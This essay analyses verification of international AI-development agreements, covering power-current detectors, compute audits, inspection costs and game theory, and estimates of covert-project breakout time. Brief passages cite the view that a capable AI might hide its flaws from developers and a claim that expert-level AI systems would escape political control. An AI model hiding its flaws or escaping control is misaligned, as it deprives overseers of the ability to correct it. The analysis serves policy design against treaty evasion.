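Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into an AI chip and trained a detector on recordings of permitted work. The detector caught all 188 episodes of prohibited training mixed in with permitted work, after a median of three seconds. A random visit, by contrast, might come weeks after a covert run began, or not at all.

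Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 30,000 chips with a detector each would produce about 82,000 false alarms a day, though one alarm is too few to establish a rate. Monitors could also ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should set off thousands of detectors together. A bigger weakness is that the detector can miss prohibited training without any sign of a problem if the recordings of permitted work are corrupt, so inspectors need to supervise those recordings.

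Auditors could also check how companies use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen proposed that AI companies log every job and sort the jobs into research that makes AI more capable and everything else. The companies would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen think the basic method would not withstand the pressure to cheat during a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

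An error of that size could still hide a large training run. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with 500,000 H100-equivalents could have 30,000 unaccounted for, enough for the reference run. At a company with 100,000, the error would cover only 6,000 chips, which would need about 16 months to complete the same run. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any particular detail. The auditors they propose would also see code, data and some conversations with AI models, so the method would be much harder to use between rival governments than within one country.

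Visits may not cost more than verification hardware. If a team of five spent a week on each inspection, monthly visits to 100 sites would take about 130 inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that today's nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, but say that senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 or more. Even at $500,000 each, the inspectors would cost about $67 million a year. Plan A estimates that verification hardware would add 0.1–1% to a data center's cost, which implies a one-time expense of roughly $94–940 million if each site had as many chips as the reference run.

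The stronger argument for sensors is that they would cover all 97 days of the reference run, and could do so with fewer foreigners in the building. But the sensors are not ready yet, as David (in Somerville) warns. If governments signed an agreement today that kept data centers running, they would have to start with visits and move money to sensors as tests showed that the sensors worked. They would still need some surprise inspections to check that nobody had tampered with the equipment.

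## How delay changes breakout and detection

Other governments could learn about a covert training run from sources besides inspectors and sensors. Satellites might photograph an unexplained building, an employee might talk, or an auditor might notice that some chips never reached the address in the sales records. Any of these could happen on any day, so a cheater that works more slowly risks them for longer. The evasion tax can therefore raise the chance of discovery even if the inspectors who cause the delay never find anything.

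Breakout time is the time a violator needs to get from the decision to cheat to a significant capability. Detection time is the time between the start of the violation and its discovery. An agreement protects its parties if they detect a violation early enough to respond before breakout. On the standard view, inspections help by shortening detection time. An evasion tax that delays the violator also helps, because it lengthens breakout time. A tax that only raises the violator's spending does neither, because a state that buys extra chips to make up for its pauses still finishes on day 97.

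### What extra days do for discovery

Suppose that sources other than inspectors discover covert training once in 300 days on average, with the same chance every day. Then:

Chance of discovery = 1 − e^(−length of the run in days ÷ 300)

The chance of discovery is 28% for the 97-day reference run. At half speed, the run takes 194 days and the chance rises to 48%, but a delay that large would be unusual. Pausing for monthly three-day visits would stretch the run to only 108 days and raise the chance to 30%.

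The figure of 300 days is invented, and assuming a constant daily chance of discovery probably overstates the benefit of delay. Some projects will be much better hidden than others. If half of them would never be discovered and the other half would take 150 days to discover on average, the average daily chance at the start would still be 1 in 300. But halving the speed of the run would raise the chance of discovery only from 24% to 36%, because the extra days would not expose the well-hidden half.

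Preparations matter too, since breakout time starts with the decision to cheat. If the state first spent 180 days getting chips and fitting out a building, and faced the same daily chance of discovery throughout, others would have a 60% chance of discovering the project before training ended. Training at half speed would raise that to 71%, a gain of 11 percentage points, compared with 20 when preparations are left out. A day of delay has the same effect whether inspections add it to the preparations or to the training.

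A longer run helps some sources of detection more than others. An employee who knows about the project can report it during a pause as easily as at any other time, but a power sensor has little to detect while the chips are off. Computing logs may even become less useful. The reference run uses 30% of the capacity of a 100,000-chip site for 97 days. If the state spread the same work evenly over 194 days, only 15% of capacity would be unexplained.

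The compute audits proposed by Dean and Larsen might achieve a 6% margin of error. To hide within that margin, the state would have to spread the run over about 485 days, and by then the other sources would have had an 80% chance of discovering it. Accurate logs can therefore help even when the state stays just inside their margin of error.

### When the precautions hide the run better

So far, the cheater has lost time without becoming harder to discover, but precautions usually buy some concealment. Suppose that they halve the daily chance of discovery, to once in 600 days on average, and stretch the reference run from 97 days to 120:

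1 − e^(−120 ÷ 600) ≈ 18%

The run takes 23 days longer, yet others are less likely to discover it than if the state had taken no precautions. The chance of discovery would stay at 28% only if the run took 194 days. In general, delay makes discovery more likely only if the length of the run grows by a larger factor than the daily chance of discovery shrinks.

The other parties benefit most when a cheater's precautions work only against inspectors. Pausing for a visit is one example, since it doesn't keep employees quiet or fix a gap in the sales records. General secrecy is worse for the other parties, because a project that tells its staff less is harder for both informers and inspectors to expose. A cheater that cares about secrecy will look for precautions that protect it from more than inspections.

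Discovery also has to come early enough for a response. If governments need some number of days to respond, only discoveries at least that long before the end of the run count. For the three cases above, the chance of a timely discovery is:

| Days needed to respond | No precautions (97 days) | Half speed, no better hidden (194 days) | Better hidden (120 days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 28% | 48% | 18% |
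| 30 | 20% | 42% | 14% |
| 60 | 12% | 36% | 10% |
| 90 | 2% | 29% | 5% |

If a response takes 90 days, almost any discovery of the undelayed run comes too late. The 23 extra days are then worth more to the other parties than the lost chance of discovery. The two effects balance when a response takes about 74 days.

Governments could easily need that long. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares AI with nuclear weapons, where radar gives a clear sign that missiles are in the air. The equivalent sign for AI might be a panel of experts, who often disagree, concluding that something dangerous has happened or might have. The critique argues that Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI, has no procedure for settling disputes over such findings short of the two countries destroying each other's computing power. One of the scenario's creators replied that governments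 would have to handle disputes case by case, which would still be better than having no agreement, and invited better proposals. Until there is a better procedure, a realistic response time should include weeks of argument about the evidence.

### Evasion costs in the inspection game

The other parties may also react to the evasion tax by inspecting less. In the basic inspection game, both sides act at random because each could exploit a predictable opponent. To add the tax, let b be a state's gain from undetected cheating, F its loss if inspectors catch it, and c the cost of evasion, which it pays either way. Complying is worth 0. If p is the chance of getting caught, then:

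Value of cheating = (1 − p)b − pF − c

The state is indifferent between cheating and complying when this equals zero:

p = (b − c) ÷ (b + F)

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, p is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. An evasion cost of 2 lowers it to 8 ÷ 50, or 16%. If every visit catches a cheater in the act, inspectors can visit a fifth less often and still leave the state indifferent between cheating and complying.

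The evasion tax does not make states cheat less often in this game, because the frequency of cheating depends on the inspectors' incentives. Suppose that a visit costs the inspecting side 1 unit and an undetected violation does it 20 units of damage, while a violation that inspectors catch does none. Visiting is then worthwhile only if the state cheats at least 5% of the time. If states cheated less than that, inspectors would stop visiting, and cheating would become attractive again. If states cheated more, inspectors would visit constantly, and states would no longer gain from cheating. The 5% depends on the cost of a visit and the damage from a violation, and the evasion tax changes neither.

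| | No evasion cost | Evasion cost of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a visit | 20% | 16% |
| Chance that the state cheats | 5% | 5% |
| Average cost of visits | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Average damage from undetected violations | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Total for the inspecting side | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The inspecting side saves 0.04 on visits but loses the same amount because it misses more violations. The inspected state gets an average of 0 in both cases, so the tax benefits neither side in this equilibrium.

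The result fails if inspectors don't cut back on visits. If a treaty fixes the chance of a visit at 20% and the evasion cost is 2, cheating is worth 8 − 8 − 2 = −2, so the state complies. This resembles von Stengel's finding that an inspector does better by committing to a random schedule in advance. Governments that want the tax to deter cheating should therefore not use it as a reason to spend less on visits.

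The result would also change if the tax were so high that c exceeded b, since cheating would then lose money even if no inspector ever came. But a state incurs most of these costs because it expects inspectors, so the costs would shrink if the visits stopped.

The tax might also make each violation less harmful by forcing cheaters to train more slowly or on a smaller scale. In the simple game, reducing the harm leads to more cheating. If an undetected violation did damage of 10 instead of 20, inspectors would have less reason to visit, and states would cheat 10% of the time. The total loss to the inspecting side would still be 1.

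Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the cheater must incur c and gets no protection from it. Suppose instead that precautions are optional, and that a visit always catches a careless cheater but catches a careful one only half the time. Inspectors then have to visit more often, 32% of the time, to make careful cheating unattractive, because only half of their visits would catch it. States cheat 10% of the time instead of 5%, because each visit is worth half as much to the inspectors.

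If the optional precautions were less effective, the required chance of a visit would be lower than 32%, but never below 20%, because the state could then cheat without precautions. Precautions therefore reduce the number of visits needed only when the state can't opt out of them. For example, permanent cameras might force it to work slowly, while visits catch whatever the cameras miss.

### Ten days or a year

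The same percentage tax can be trivial or important, depending on how long the covert project would otherwise take. A ten percent tax adds about ten days to the reference run and a year to a ten-year project.

Ten days may be enough to confirm a suspicion or arrange a call between two leaders, but it would hardly help to make AI safe. In the interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project created Plan A, says that learning how to build a superintelligence that shares human values would probably take more than a year. He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough. One reason is that a capable AI might hide its flaws until it was too late to correct them, so developers couldn't rely on testing and fixing. Stopping several times to reassess or retrain models could also add to the time needed.

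A year would be more useful for that research, provided that somebody did it.

### Plan A and the hidden 1.5%

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, contains the best-known estimate of a very long breakout time. It estimates that a covert project would need a decade or more to gain a decisive advantage with the 1.5% of chips that the two governments fail to locate. The other 98.5% go to data centers where each government can audit the other, according to *Introducing Plan A*.

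The main reason is a shortage of compute. One of the scenario's creators says in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the agreement, even if the cheating state had planned ahead competently. The reference run would take eight years instead of 97 days with a thirtieth of its chips.

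But the covert project in the scenario is far larger, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete the reference run in six days. Most of its ten years go into the research needed to get from the AI of about 2030 to AI that outperforms the best human experts, and then beyond. How long breakout takes therefore depends on how "significant capability" is defined. If the agreement is meant to prevent any training run of 10^26 operations, this project could break out in less than a week of training, but if the aim is to prevent a decisive advantage, breakout may take a decade.

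Random inspections would contribute to that decade mostly indirectly. Inspectors never visit the hidden sites, so the project doesn't have to pause for them. But they can make the other 98.5% of the chips unattractive for covert work, which leaves the cheater with too few. Chip tracking would contribute the rest. Any further 10% tax would have to come from secrecy at the hidden sites, where satellites and informers are the main danger.

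The creator who commented on the plan's modeling put the chance that such a project would reach top-expert AI undetected before 2040 at about 10%. If staying hidden for ten years were the only difficulty, other governments would take an average of 4.3 years to discover such a project. An extra year would then reduce the chance of success from 10% to about 8%. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because the 10% also accounts for possible technical failure.

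The same creator put the chance that the agreement collapses or seriously weakens by then at about 50%, five times as high. *Introducing Plan A* supports this worry with some history. START and New START, the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, together lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A project that needs ten years poses little danger during a two-year agreement, but seven reference runs would fit into those two years.

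If the agreement collapsed, the value of the delay would also change, because every party could then train openly. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* mentions Tom Davidson's worry about "dry tinder", the computing power that countries would accumulate during the agreement and could suddenly turn to AI research. Kokotajlo accepts that a renewed race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. Plan A's remedy is to destroy the new data centers if the agreement breaks down. If that failed, a year's delay to a small hidden project would matter much less than the race between the large ones.

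Some critics have a different reason for thinking the decade is illusory. One commenter expects superintelligence within a few years of the start of such a plan, because millions of legal AI systems as capable as top human experts would escape any political control. If that is right, how long a covert project takes matters little, because the danger comes from the data centers that inspectors already visit.

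Another commenter asked how the estimate accounts for a rush to develop a more brain-like AI architecture, which might need much less compute. A creator replied that such sudden breakthroughs have been rare, and that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. That is decent evidence against expecting a breakthrough in a given year, but weaker evidence against expecting one within ten years, particularly if AI systems are doing some of the research.

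### Delay when AI progress is fast

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a combined index of AI tests grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the acceleration beginning in April 2024. A benchmark from the AI evaluation organization METR shows a similar acceleration of 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

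A covert project might not match that pace. The leading companies have far more compute than such a project would, and can use their best models freely. Plan A says a covert project would have great difficulty using the legal expert-level AIs for its research, because monitors would watch how people used them. It would have to run its own AI researchers on the same scarce chips it needed for training. If the project did double its speed, its ten years would become five, and a 10% evasion tax would delay it by six months instead of a year.

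Fast progress makes each day of delay more valuable if the agreement lets compliant developers keep advancing. A cheater that loses ten days then falls behind by ten days of their work, which is now about twice as much progress as before. If the agreement has frozen legal AI development, the cheater finishes ten days later but loses no ground to anyone.

Better algorithms also shorten the covert run itself. As Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. The following table shows what this would do to a run that matches the reference run's capability but starts a year later on the same 30,000 chips. Its last column gives the time in which software alone would make up for having 30 times less compute:

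| Compute needed halves every | Length of the run a year later | Chance of discovery | Time to make up for 30 times less compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 69 days | 20% | 9.8 years |
| 1 year | 49 days | 15% | 4.9 years |
| 6 months | 24 days | 8% | 2.5 years |

After a year at the fastest of these rates, a 10% tax would cause only about two and a half days of delay. The other parties would have to discover covert training once every 75 days on average, instead of once every 300, to keep the original 28% chance of detection.

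The last column is much too simple to be a forecast. It measures how soon a small project could match what the leading companies had already achieved, whereas Plan A's decade refers to going beyond that. It also assumes that the covert project gets every improvement. In the scenario, companies must publish their AI research, so a covert project would learn much of what they learn. To limit this, the governments slow work on algorithms and let legal AI improve mainly through more computing power, which is harder to copy. A decade therefore seems plausible if that policy works, and too optimistic if algorithms keep improving as they have recently. The scenario's creators had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

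Other governments might not know that the breakout time had shrunk. A government deciding how often to inspect would have to guess how efficient a rival's secret methods were. If it assumed the old breakout time of 97 days when the real one was 24, its inspections could easily come too late.

The parties could lower the legal limit on training compute as algorithms improved, to keep it at the same level of capability. That would cover runs that would otherwise become legal because they needed less compute, but inspectors would still have less time to discover illegal runs. Smaller sites would also become suspect, because after a year of progress at the fastest rate in the table, a cheater willing to take the original 97 days would need 7,500 chips instead of 30,000.
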